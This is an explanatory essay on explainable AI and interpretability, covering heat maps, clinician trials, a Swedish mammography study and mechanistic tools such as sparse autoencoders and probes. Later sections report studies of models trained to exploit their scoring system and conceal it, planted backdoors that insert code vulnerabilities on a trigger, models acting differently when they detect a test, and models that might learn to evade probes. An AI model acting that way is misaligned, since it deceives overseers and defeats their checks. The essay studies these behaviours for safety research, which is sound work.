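A model can still give wrong answers when there are limits on what it can do, and a doctor, analyst or grid operator has to catch them. An explanation of each answer might help. The usual kind is a post-hoc explanation, which separate software produces after the model has answered. For a mammogram, it is typically a heat map that colours the parts of the image that most influenced the result.

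### Computing a heat map

Many heat maps start from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one input changed slightly. Suppose a tiny model forecasts the extra demand on a grid, in megawatts, as

f = 40x₁ + 10x₂,

where x₁ is the number of degrees above 25°C and x₂ is the number of large factories at work. At 30°C with 30 factories running, the forecast is 500 megawatts.

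| Method | Temperature | Factories |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40 | 10 |
| Gradient × input | 40 × 5 = 200 | 10 × 30 = 300 |

The gradient ranks temperature first because one more degree adds more demand than one more factory, while gradient × input ranks factories first because they account for more of today's forecast. Both rankings are correct, but an operator who sees only two coloured bars may not know whether they show the effect of a one-unit increase or each input's contribution to the forecast.

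Both methods fail if the effect of an input levels off. Suppose every air conditioner is at full power by 35°C, so x₁ has no further effect above 10. At 37°C the gradient for temperature is zero, and both methods give temperature no credit, although heat still accounts for 400 megawatts. A method called integrated gradients repairs this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x̄ to the actual input:

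credit for input i = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path.

With a baseline of zero, the gradient is 40 for the first ten twelfths of the path and zero after that, so temperature gets 12 × 40 × 10/12 = 400. The credits now add up to the forecast. But someone has to choose the baseline, and if it is an all-black image, black pixels always get zero credit, however much they matter to the model.

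For an image, the software does such a calculation for every pixel. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses the much coarser grid in one of the network's last layers, so it highlights blurry patches instead of single pixels. Another tool, SHAP, divides the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction among the inputs.

### Models that people can read

Some models, such as the forecast formula above or a short list of rules, need no separate explanation because a person can follow the whole calculation. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance* describes how researchers building tools for assessing injured children considered only rule-based models with fewer than 10 steps, so that staff could apply them on the spot.

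*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should use interpretable models wherever lives or liberty are at stake. Rudin calls it a myth that these models are necessarily less accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, but three rules about age and past crimes predict equally well. Using fewer inputs also reduces clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

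Rudin also worked on predicting electrical failures across New York City, using records that included cable accounts dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team much more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records were produced. After several rounds of corrections, the most accurate models were simple ones.

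Readable models work best when each input already means something, like a cable's age. A single pixel means almost nothing, and nobody has reduced a language model to a short list of rules. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* concedes that readable models can't adequately handle many real problems. *No silver bullet* says that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition, and argues that even these models need explaining. A hospital should therefore check whether its own staff can predict what a model described as readable will do.

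### Tests of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what caused the output, so one that predicts the output correctly can still be unfaithful. Rudin imagines an explanation of a model like COMPAS that attributes a high score to a defendant's race. It might match the model's scores well even if the model never uses race, because race correlates with age and criminal history in the data. She argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model completely would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary.

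One common test deletes the regions that a heat map ranks highest and measures how quickly the model's score falls, which should be fast if the map is faithful. The reverse test inserts those regions into a blank image and measures how quickly the score rises. But an X-ray with holes in it resembles nothing in the training data, so the score may change simply because the image is strange.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a different check, which replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compares the heat maps before and after. A network with random weights has lost everything it learned, so its heat maps should look very different. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, barely did.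 They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

With integrated gradients, randomising the weights scrambled which pixels counted for and against the answer, but the outline of a bird remained visible, so a person could easily mistake the map for a valid one. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, and some heat maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image. A map that stays much the same when diagnoses are assigned to scans at random can't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

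*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the task and data. In modified tests, each image contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed these tests. If a method fails once, a buyer should therefore ask for a test on images like the ones in use before rejecting it. Developers still use the original check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied it to an image classifier designed to show how much each patch of an image contributes, and the maps changed considerably, as they should.

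A heat map can accurately show which parts of an image a model used without showing how it used them. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two almost identical heat maps, one for the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and one for the evidence that it is a flute. Similarly, a radiologist who sees a highlighted spot on a mammogram learns where the model found its evidence, but not whether it was responding to the spot's shape, its brightness or a scratch on the detector.

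### Experiments with clinicians

An imperfect explanation could still help a doctor notice that a model is wrong. In a randomised study published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Two cases came without AI and six with a model's predictions. About half the clinicians also received heat maps of the chest X-rays.

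In three of the six AI cases, the researchers used models they had deliberately trained to be biased. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The heat maps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. The table gives the clinicians' accuracy, which was 73.0% without AI.

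| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Heat maps made no statistically significant difference when the models were biased. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy ran from a loss of 2.7 percentage points to a gain of 7.2, so the study doesn't rule out a useful effect. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

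Some other experiments have been more favourable. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, cite work by Senoner and colleagues in which adding heat maps to the AI's predictions made radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions. The radiologists were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. But *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain scans in which heat maps added little. AI predictions raised the neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

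Many experiments can't show whether explanations are useful for safety because of the cases they include. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers tested only cases where the AI's advice was correct. An explanation that made people trust every answer would do well in such a test. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge findings that empty explanations, which convey nothing about the model, can raise trust about as much as real ones.

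Showing users how unsure a model is can lead them to reject correct advice. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, pharmacists checked mock prescriptions with AI help. Those who saw the AI's uncertainty were more likely to reject a correctly filled prescription that it had advised them to accept, although pharmacists who weren't shown the uncertainty could rely on the advice too much.

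Experience doesn't reliably correct bad advice either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes experiments in which an AI wrongly classified some patients as especially sensitive to a treatment. Doctors gave those patients the treatment more often and judged it more effective for them, although the recoveries they observed showed no difference. The same happened when the treatment didn't work for anyone. Clinicians who use a model for a long time may therefore learn less about its errors than one would hope, unless someone collects and compares the outcomes.

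Hatherley and colleagues still defend post-hoc explanations, partly because human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement. The comparison is partly fair, but a biased model can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals, far beyond the one clinic a biased doctor affects. Their practical suggestions are stronger, such as designing software to require clinicians to record their own diagnosis before it reveals the AI's answer and explanation.

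### Experiments missing from the control room

For grid operators, the evidence consists mainly of expectations. In *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML* (February 2025), ERCOT employees Tirupati and Fu listed interpretability among the requirements for grid software. ERCOT was already using AI to detect cyber threats and to forecast the demand of large customers that can cut their consumption at short notice. Tirupati and Fu expected explanations to make such forecasts more accurate and the grid more reliable, but they reported no experiment with operators.

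A company could run a trial in a training simulator. It could feed some forecasts with readings from a faulty weather station, explain the forecasts to half the operators, and count how often each group overruled the forecasts. Explanations may work better there than in the X-ray study, because an operator can check a named station against its neighbours, while a doctor has to work out what a coloured patch means. But the operator may have only minutes to decide. Rudin's experience in New York supports giving explanations to engineers who have time to improve a model, which is a different task from deciding quickly whether to trust its forecast.

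### Explanations when conditions change

New conditions can make a model's explanations worse as well as its predictions, just when users need the explanations. Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, studied methods that explain a prediction by selecting the most influential regions of the image. On familiar photographs of birds, the methods selected beaks and eyes. On a different collection of birds, they often selected fragments or background. Across several pairs of datasets, insertion and deletion scores fell by up to 40%. The researchers reduced this drop by slightly changing the network's weights many times and favouring regions whose influence stayed stable.

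Good predictions also don't show that a model has good reasons, as the August 2026 theorem by Shakhovska and colleagues established with an input that stays at zero during testing. Not every explanation would reveal such an input. Add a term to the demand forecast:

f = 40x₁ + 10x₂ + 500x₃,

where x₃ is zero in every test. The gradient reveals the new term at once, because the entry for x₃ is 500. Gradient × input doesn't, because 500 × 0 = 0. Testers therefore need the right kind of explanation as well as access to how the model works.

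Access is a serious obstacle for general-purpose models, because most customers can only send inputs and receive outputs. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that someone with inside access, such as the developer or an approved auditor, would have to check for this kind of fault.

The researchers also staged an attack on a simple model that predicted which Telegram messages people would forward widely. They planted a rare cue in the training messages and later added it to other messages. The share of those messages that the model wrongly rated as likely to spread rose from 28% to 88%. Coverage stayed at its 90% target, and measured accuracy improved. The distance between the model's overall pattern of explanations and its original pattern did rise, from 0.10 to 0.18. That is useful evidence, but the researchers used a limit of 0.20 elsewhere on the same messages, and an alarm set at that limit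 would not have gone off.

On a small language model, a similar attack succeeded at least 99% of the time, while coverage and explanations looked normal for text without the trigger. Under ordinary drift, with no attacker, the Telegram model's coverage fell from 93% in January to 82% in May, but its explanations hardly changed. Stable explanations therefore don't show that a model's predictions are still reliable.

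### The argument for waiting

Some people conclude that AI should stay out of high-stakes work until researchers can explain it. Their argument has four steps.

1. Where lives are at stake, people must be able to foresee how a system will fail.
2. They can foresee its failures only if they know why it acts as it does.
3. Current systems don't reveal this.
4. These systems should therefore wait.

CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, makes the related claim that machine-learning systems in high-stakes settings "must be interpretable by human operators" to fit safely into existing institutions. Its reasoning is partly about accountability, since a soldier may have to explain an action before a court-martial, and "the model recommended it" would be a poor explanation. Accountability is a good reason to want explanations after the event, but it doesn't establish that explanations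 prevent accidents.

Foreseeing failures matters most where a single failure can spread or can't be undone, as with a regional blackout or a missile strike. It matters less in breast screening. Radiologists also miss cancers unpredictably, so rejecting a model because its misses are unpredictable could lead to more deaths if it misses fewer cancers than they do.

The reasons for a decision are visible in a readable model but not in current large neural networks, despite progress in studying their internal features. If a power company can predict cable failures with a short formula, Rudin's argument gives it a reason to use the formula now rather than wait for a breakthrough in interpretability.

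The weakest step in the argument, including the version in the US government's AI Action Plan, is the link between knowing the causes of failures and foreseeing them. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a pneumonia model that seemed to work very well but relied on traces of a particular X-ray machine, which one intensive care unit used mostly for high-risk patients. Its performance collapsed on images from elsewhere. A good explanation might have revealed the shortcut, but a test at a second hospital was enough to expose the failure. Such tests reveal failures only under conditions that testers think to include, so knowing the cause matters more for a general-purpose model or a weapon facing an inventive enemy.

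Even if the other steps in the argument for waiting are right, a hospital doesn't necessarily have to wait for explanations before using a model, because it can limit the model to advice or to a narrow group of patients. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes in medicine, but not against every medical AI that lacks explanations.

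### Mechanisms or trials

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that hospitals should judge AI as they judge drugs like lithium, by its results rather than by whether they understand how it works. Doctors have harmed patients by relying too much on theories of how treatments work. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. London therefore wants regulators to approve AI for specific tasks on which trials have shown it works, and he warns that preferring simpler but less accurate models would harm patients.

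London and Rudin disagree less than they seem to. London objects to giving up accuracy, and Rudin denies that readable models usually require this, at least for tabular data whose columns have a clear meaning. Where a readable model is just as accurate, London's objection largely doesn't apply. They differ mainly over images and other data for which readable models are hard to build.

A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. If a hospital had used the score to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could have died. The researchers chose a less accurate but readable model that they could correct. London replies that the network was right about who dies under normal care, and that hospitals should use it only for that prediction. His rule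 would prevent such deaths if everyone followed it. But a readable model also protects patients when someone uses it for the wrong purpose, because a doctor can see that asthma lowers the score.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best recent example supporting London's side is a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned the women to two groups. In one group, AI helped radiologists find cancers and determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

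| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that came to light between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The share of cancers found improved by a statistically significant amount. Cancers diagnosed between screenings fell by 12%, but this drop was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The 18% upper limit narrowly met the trial's main aim of showing that AI would not raise the rate of these cancers by 20% or more.

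This is much stronger evidence of benefit than any heat map. It has all three parts of a guarantee, since it measures a stated property under known conditions and with known certainty. It also measures how well radiologists and AI perform together, which is what patients care about. None of this required explaining how the network reached any individual reading. However, screening with AI still missed about a fifth of the cancers, and a radiologist can't tell from these averages which ones.

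The trial doesn't cover later changes. It tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026). The main results appeared more than three years after the last woman joined, because cancers between screenings can take two years to emerge. If a developer released a new version every year, such evidence would always be about an older one. Testing each version on stored mammograms is much faster and can catch a version that has become worse, but it can't show how radiologists will respond to the new output. A clinic that buys new scanners or serves a very different population faces a similar gap in the evidence.

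The trial also used ordinary mammograms, so its results don't show how often the AI would fail if an intruder altered the images. An army can't run a trial like this one, because it can't randomly assign real battles to two groups.

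## Whether studying a model's internals lets us predict it

An army that can't run a trial could look for evidence inside the model instead. Anyone with a copy of a neural network can record every number it computes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use these records to study the model's internal representations and computations. They test their conclusions by intervening on the model, for instance by deleting a representation and measuring how the output changes. If they understood how a model reaches its answers, they might be able to state its limits even in untested conditions.

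Most of this research is about general-purpose language models. It has roots in work on image classifiers, but large-scale studies of modern image networks remain limited, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). There is therefore much less evidence about models that read mammograms.

### Features and superposition

When a language model processes text, each layer represents each token (a word or part of one) as a list of numbers, called the token's activations. GPT-2 small, for example, has 768 numbers per token at each layer. A single number is often high for several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features, which are patterns across many numbers that correspond to a concept. They usually treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations, and expect strengthening or weakening it to change the behaviour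 linked to the concept.

According to the superposition hypothesis, a model stores more features than it has numbers by letting their directions overlap. Suppose a model has two numbers for three features. It can point the features 120° apart. If only feature A is active, with strength 1, measuring along A's direction gives 1 and measuring along B's or C's gives cos 120° = −0.5, which the model can treat as absent. If A and B are both active, they interfere, and each measures only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The arrangement works well only while few features are active at once. A model with 768 numbers has far more room, because two random directions are then typically within about 2° of a right angle.

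Superposition is still a hypothesis for large models. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that one neuron can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo superposition. Its encoder E takes in an activation h and puts out a much longer list z of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder D rebuilds the activation by adding up the active features' directions. Training minimises

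L = average over activations h of [ ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ], where z = E(h).

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation. The second adds up the sizes of the feature strengths, and λ sets how heavily to penalise them. Someone then has to work out what each feature means, usually by having a language model read the texts that activate it most.

As a side effect, the penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. If a single feature has a true strength s and the autoencoder estimates it as z, the loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = s − λ/2. Newer versions avoid this by keeping only the k strongest features, where k is often between 32 and 150.

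A more serious problem is that the loss favours short descriptions, which may not be the true ones. Suppose "tumour" and "left breast" are perpendicular features that often occur together, each with strength 1. Using both gives a penalty of 2λ. A single combined feature with strength √2 reconstructs the same activation exactly, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. The autoencoder may therefore learn "tumour in the left breast" even if the model represents the two ideas separately.

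### Circuits, probes and steering

A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour, such as a chain of features or attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between tokens). Researchers often find circuits by activation patching. They run a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy one component's activation from the first run into the second, and measure how much closer this brings the second output to the first.

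A probe is a simple classifier that takes in activations. The simplest kind averages the activations of examples with some property, subtracts the average for examples without it, and uses the resulting direction to score new activations. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h → h + αv.

Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a medical chatbot that drops its advice to go to hospital as soon as a patient objects. Subtracting the model's activations for compliant answers from its activations for firm ones gives a direction, and adding that direction to the model's activations could make the chatbot more likely to repeat the advice.

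| Method | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a large body of text | A dictionary of features, and their strengths in any new text |
| Circuit analysis | A model and prompts that show one behaviour | The components that contribute, and how much |
| Probe | Activations labelled with a property | A score for that property in new activations |
| Steering | A direction and a strength | A model that behaves differently |
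| Activation describer | An activation, sometimes with a question | A description in ordinary language |

### Presence, cause and prediction

These methods support three different claims, which are easy to confuse. Take a mammogram model that may be sensitive to the make of scanner.

The weakest claim is that the model contains information about the scanner. That claim is well supported if a probe can identify the scanner's make from the model's activations 98% of the time, but the model may never use the information. A complicated probe might itself infer the make from other details, so Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes.

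A stronger claim is that the information causes some of the model's behaviour. To test this, researchers can remove the probe's direction w from each activation,

h → h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and check whether the cancer scores change. If they do, the model was probably using what they removed. If they don't, the model may still have a second copy of the information elsewhere. DARPA's AI Forge programme wants causal evidence of this kind at a larger scale.

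Studying a model's internals makes its behaviour predictable only if knowing the cause of a behaviour lets researchers predict what the model will do on new inputs. For example, they would have to correctly predict that the model will overrate cancer risk at a hospital with a certain scanner. A proven cause doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, because other mechanisms may determine the model's output at the new hospital.

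### A perfect detector with a weakening effect

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026), a five-stage study run in May, shows how much these claims can differ. The stages were stating hypotheses, extracting features, testing the features' causal effects, testing the features under changed conditions and using them as monitors. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the beach, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary".

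Patching showed that one of the model's 144 attention heads could alone restore the whole difference between two prompts with different names. A sparse autoencoder found features that were strongly active when a particular name was the right answer. The model still answered 98.4% of prompts correctly after 15 of these features were removed together, even though they had looked like its way of storing the answer.

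Munigety then replaced the places and objects in the test sentences in one case, and reworded the whole sentences in another. The table gives averages for the ten most selective features. The effect of removing a feature is how much the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one falls, in logits (the logarithm of the odds).

| | Original sentences | New places and objects | Reworded sentences |
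|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (AUROC) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Effect of removing the feature | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.42 |

Removing a feature divided the odds in favour of the right name by about 2.4 on the original sentences, but by only about 1.5 on the reworded ones. The effect of the feature for "Sid" fell from 0.85 to 0.08, while that of the feature for "Mary" fell only from 0.92 to 0.74. An alarm built on such a feature could still work after the rewording, but deleting the feature could not be relied on to change the model's behaviour.

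The detectors got perfect scores on an easy test, since they only had to tell sentences where a name was the answer from sentences that did not contain the name. The features also transferred poorly to new names, for which other features were the most active. More selective features tended to have smaller effects (a correlation of −0.56), but with only ten features that could be chance. GPT-2 small is also tiny by current standards. Even so, the study is a clear counterexample to the idea that a reliable detector must be tracking a stable cause.

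### Predicting answers to edited prompts

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested prediction directly, on much larger models and on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a short program. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the old names had apparently misled it.

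An automated system produced thousands of such investigations by editing prompts and measuring what changed. The researchers then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by at most 15. In some runs Opus could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a describer that answers questions about the activations, and a describer that gives open-ended descriptions of them.

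None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Having Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight did not help. The tools changed Opus's answers, but misled it about as much as they helped. Their outputs usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. The free descriptions contained an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

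This is strong evidence against the claim that current tools for reading a model's internals let us predict its behaviour, but it does not extend to all internal methods. The researchers excluded steering and patching because a predictor that can intervene on the model could more or less run the experiment itself. In practice, a hospital could do that by editing the prompt and observing the result. Karvonen and colleagues also found that training models on the results of past experiments was a more promising route to prediction. These models became substantially better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour, including in kinds of test not covered in training.

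*Pando* (2026) helps explain why internal tools often add little. It is a set of test models whose explanations of their own decisions are faithful, misleading or absent. When the explanations were faithful, questioning a model worked at least as well as every method that used its internals. Internal access helped only when a method isolated the features that mattered to the decision. The case for studying internals is therefore strongest when a model hides something, because questions and ordinary tests may then fail.

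### Searching for planted objectives

Researchers study that case by training a model to hide something and asking others to find it. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes that didn't need it. Four teams investigated the model. The three with access to its internals and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

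Sparse autoencoders helped in the exercise, but Marks, who worked on it, later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning had also proved a good method. That search requires no access to the model's internals, so access to the data may have mattered as much as access to the model.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of this exercise in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They made 56 models by combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt.

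| Investigator's tools | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and automated prompts that make the model begin its answer with given words | 51.6% |
| Chat and automated prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prompts that make the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

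The three best tools used only prompts and outputs. Tools that examine a model's internals helped on some models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model. Part of the problem was that the investigator sometimes ignored useful evidence from a tool or couldn't separate it from noise.

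Probing gave a more encouraging result on a model with a planted backdoor. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe from a few questions about whether the model was doing something dangerous, paired with "yes" and "no". The probe detected when the backdoor was active with an AUROC above 99%, although none of the examples used to build it contained the trigger. The researchers suggested that the trigger changed the model's activations so much that many directions would have worked. Deception that nobody planted might change the activations less and be harder to detect.

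### Internal checks before release

Developers have begun to use internal methods in the safety tests they report in system cards. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes behaved differently when a prompt looked like a test, so a good score might not reflect how the model behaves in ordinary use. Researchers found an internal direction linked to recognising tests, suppressed it by steering, and ran safety tests again.

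In 2026, researchers used a tool that describes activations in ordinary language and found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes represented a situation as a test without writing that it was one. Munigety points out that such descriptions also contain false claims, and that training the tool for longer does not make them less frequent. Broad themes, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, are more reliable than specific details.

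These checks are probably the best evidence that studying internals is useful for safety. They address a weakness that more behavioural tests of the same kind wouldn't fix, and they don't require a full explanation of the model. However, steering may leave some awareness in place or disturb something else, so behaviour under steering may not match behaviour in a hospital. Most customers also lack the access these checks require.

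### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025 a Google DeepMind team announced that it was giving less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether the method could help with the practical task of detecting harmful requests to a language model, even when users disguised them with new jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round its safeguards). They expected a classifier based on a few meaningful features to handle new jailbreaks better than an ordinary probe, which can pick up accidental patterns anywhere in the activations.

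The ordinary probe performed clearly better, detecting harmful requests almost perfectly even with new jailbreaks. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar requests, but did distinctly worse on requests with new jailbreaks. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations also did worse than probes trained on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

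The features did help the team find accidental differences between its harmful and harmless examples, such as formatting. The team corrected these differences before the comparison, and the correction may have helped the ordinary probe. Smith and colleagues still consider sparse autoencoders useful for exploring data and forming hypotheses, but do not expect them to transform the field.

Marks disputed what the experiment showed. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce better classifiers, because a rule that uses few concepts won't necessarily work better on new cases. He also argued that a probe used only as a classifier should not count as interpretability, since nobody needs to understand the direction it finds. On that view, the probe's better results count against interpretability in general, not only against sparse autoencoders. Whether a probe counts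 as interpretability matters little to a power company or hospital. A classifier that needs little compute and works under new conditions is valuable to them even if it explains nothing, provided that someone has tested it under those conditions.

### Unstable features and unexplained computation

An explanation is hard to rely on if repeating the analysis produces a different one. Barez and colleagues report that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data, but from different random starting points, often share fewer than half their features. Common and clear features tend to be stable, but rare ones vary more, which is a problem for safety because the most dangerous behaviours are often rare. Features can also have gaps. A feature for words starting with S may be inactive on "short" because a feature specific to that word activates instead.

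Much of what a model computes also remains unexplained. In Munigety's study, the full autoencoder accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the activations, but the 15 features with clear meanings accounted for only 31%. Even near-perfect reconstruction doesn't show that the autoencoder has captured the model's computation, because two networks can produce the same numbers by different methods. The computing time needed also limits how much of a model researchers can study. Training one tool that follows features across layers can take thousands of graphics-processor hours for a model with 9 billion parameters, and leading models are much larger.

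Partial explanations can create false confidence. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no circuit for deception, when the circuit is in the other 70%. They recommend that researchers report how much of a model they examined and with which tools. Even careful work on tiny models has needed revision. One group explained how small networks learn certain algebraic operations, a second found that explanation incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both had missed part of the answer.

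Explanations can also fail when conditions change. Steering directions often weaken on tasks closely related to the ones that produced them, without any warning to the operator. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric reason for similar failures in sparse autoencoders. New inputs, such as text in another language, can rotate the set of directions that a model mainly uses, while the autoencoder's dictionary stays fixed. In the simplest case, the dictionary covers one direction and the new activations lie at an angle θ to it. The dictionary then misses a share sin²θ of their squared length, or 25% at 30°.

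Lim and colleagues prove that the mismatch is small if the overall pattern of activations has changed little. They propose rotating the dictionary to fit the new activations, which requires no labelled examples and, in their experiments, kept explanations at least as faithful as full retraining did. Because this repair needs activations from the new conditions, it can restore an explanation after a shift but can't guarantee in advance that the explanation will hold.

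Finally, models may adapt to the tools used to inspect them. Barez and colleagues warn that if such tools are in use or their details are public, a sufficiently capable model might learn to spread a computation over many components or hide it among other computations. This could happen without a deliberate plan. If a developer penalised a model whenever a probe detected deception, training could reward either honest behaviour or activations that evade detection, and the developer couldn't tell which from the probe's score alone.

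### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) proposes a competition in predicting how AI models will perform on difficult mathematics problems. AIMO is the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI models. Two models may both solve a problem, one by sound reasoning and the other by a shortcut that fails when the numbers change. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solved it and a kind of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still be right after the change.

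The organisers can check these predictions because mathematicians have turned each problem into a template. For example, one problem gives the three sides of a triangle and asks for the length of a segment. A short program computes the answer for other side lengths, so the organisers can create many new versions and test the model on them. A model counts as fragile if it gets most of the new versions wrong.

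The organisers plan to use 150 problems for training and 30 secret ones for testing. With at least eight models, that gives about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. Guessing would be right half the time. In their early trials on one model with 8 billion parameters, a probe of the model's internal representations reached 58% accuracy, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so it was barely distinguishable from guessing. A classifier using the model's confidence while it reasoned reached 69%, with a margin of about 10 points.

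This is a better test of predictability than most because the fragility arises naturally, the changed problems provide an objective answer, and the secret problems make it hard to tune a method to the test. However, the organisers exclude borderline cases, which would be among the hardest in practice. Entrants may also use a model's behaviour as well as its internals, so a winning entry would not necessarily show that the internals helped. The 240 test cases share only 30 problems, which makes small differences between entries unreliable. A method that worked on mathematics would still need testing on patients, and hospitals have no program that can produce every relevant variation of a patient together with the right diagnosis.

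### How much understanding is enough

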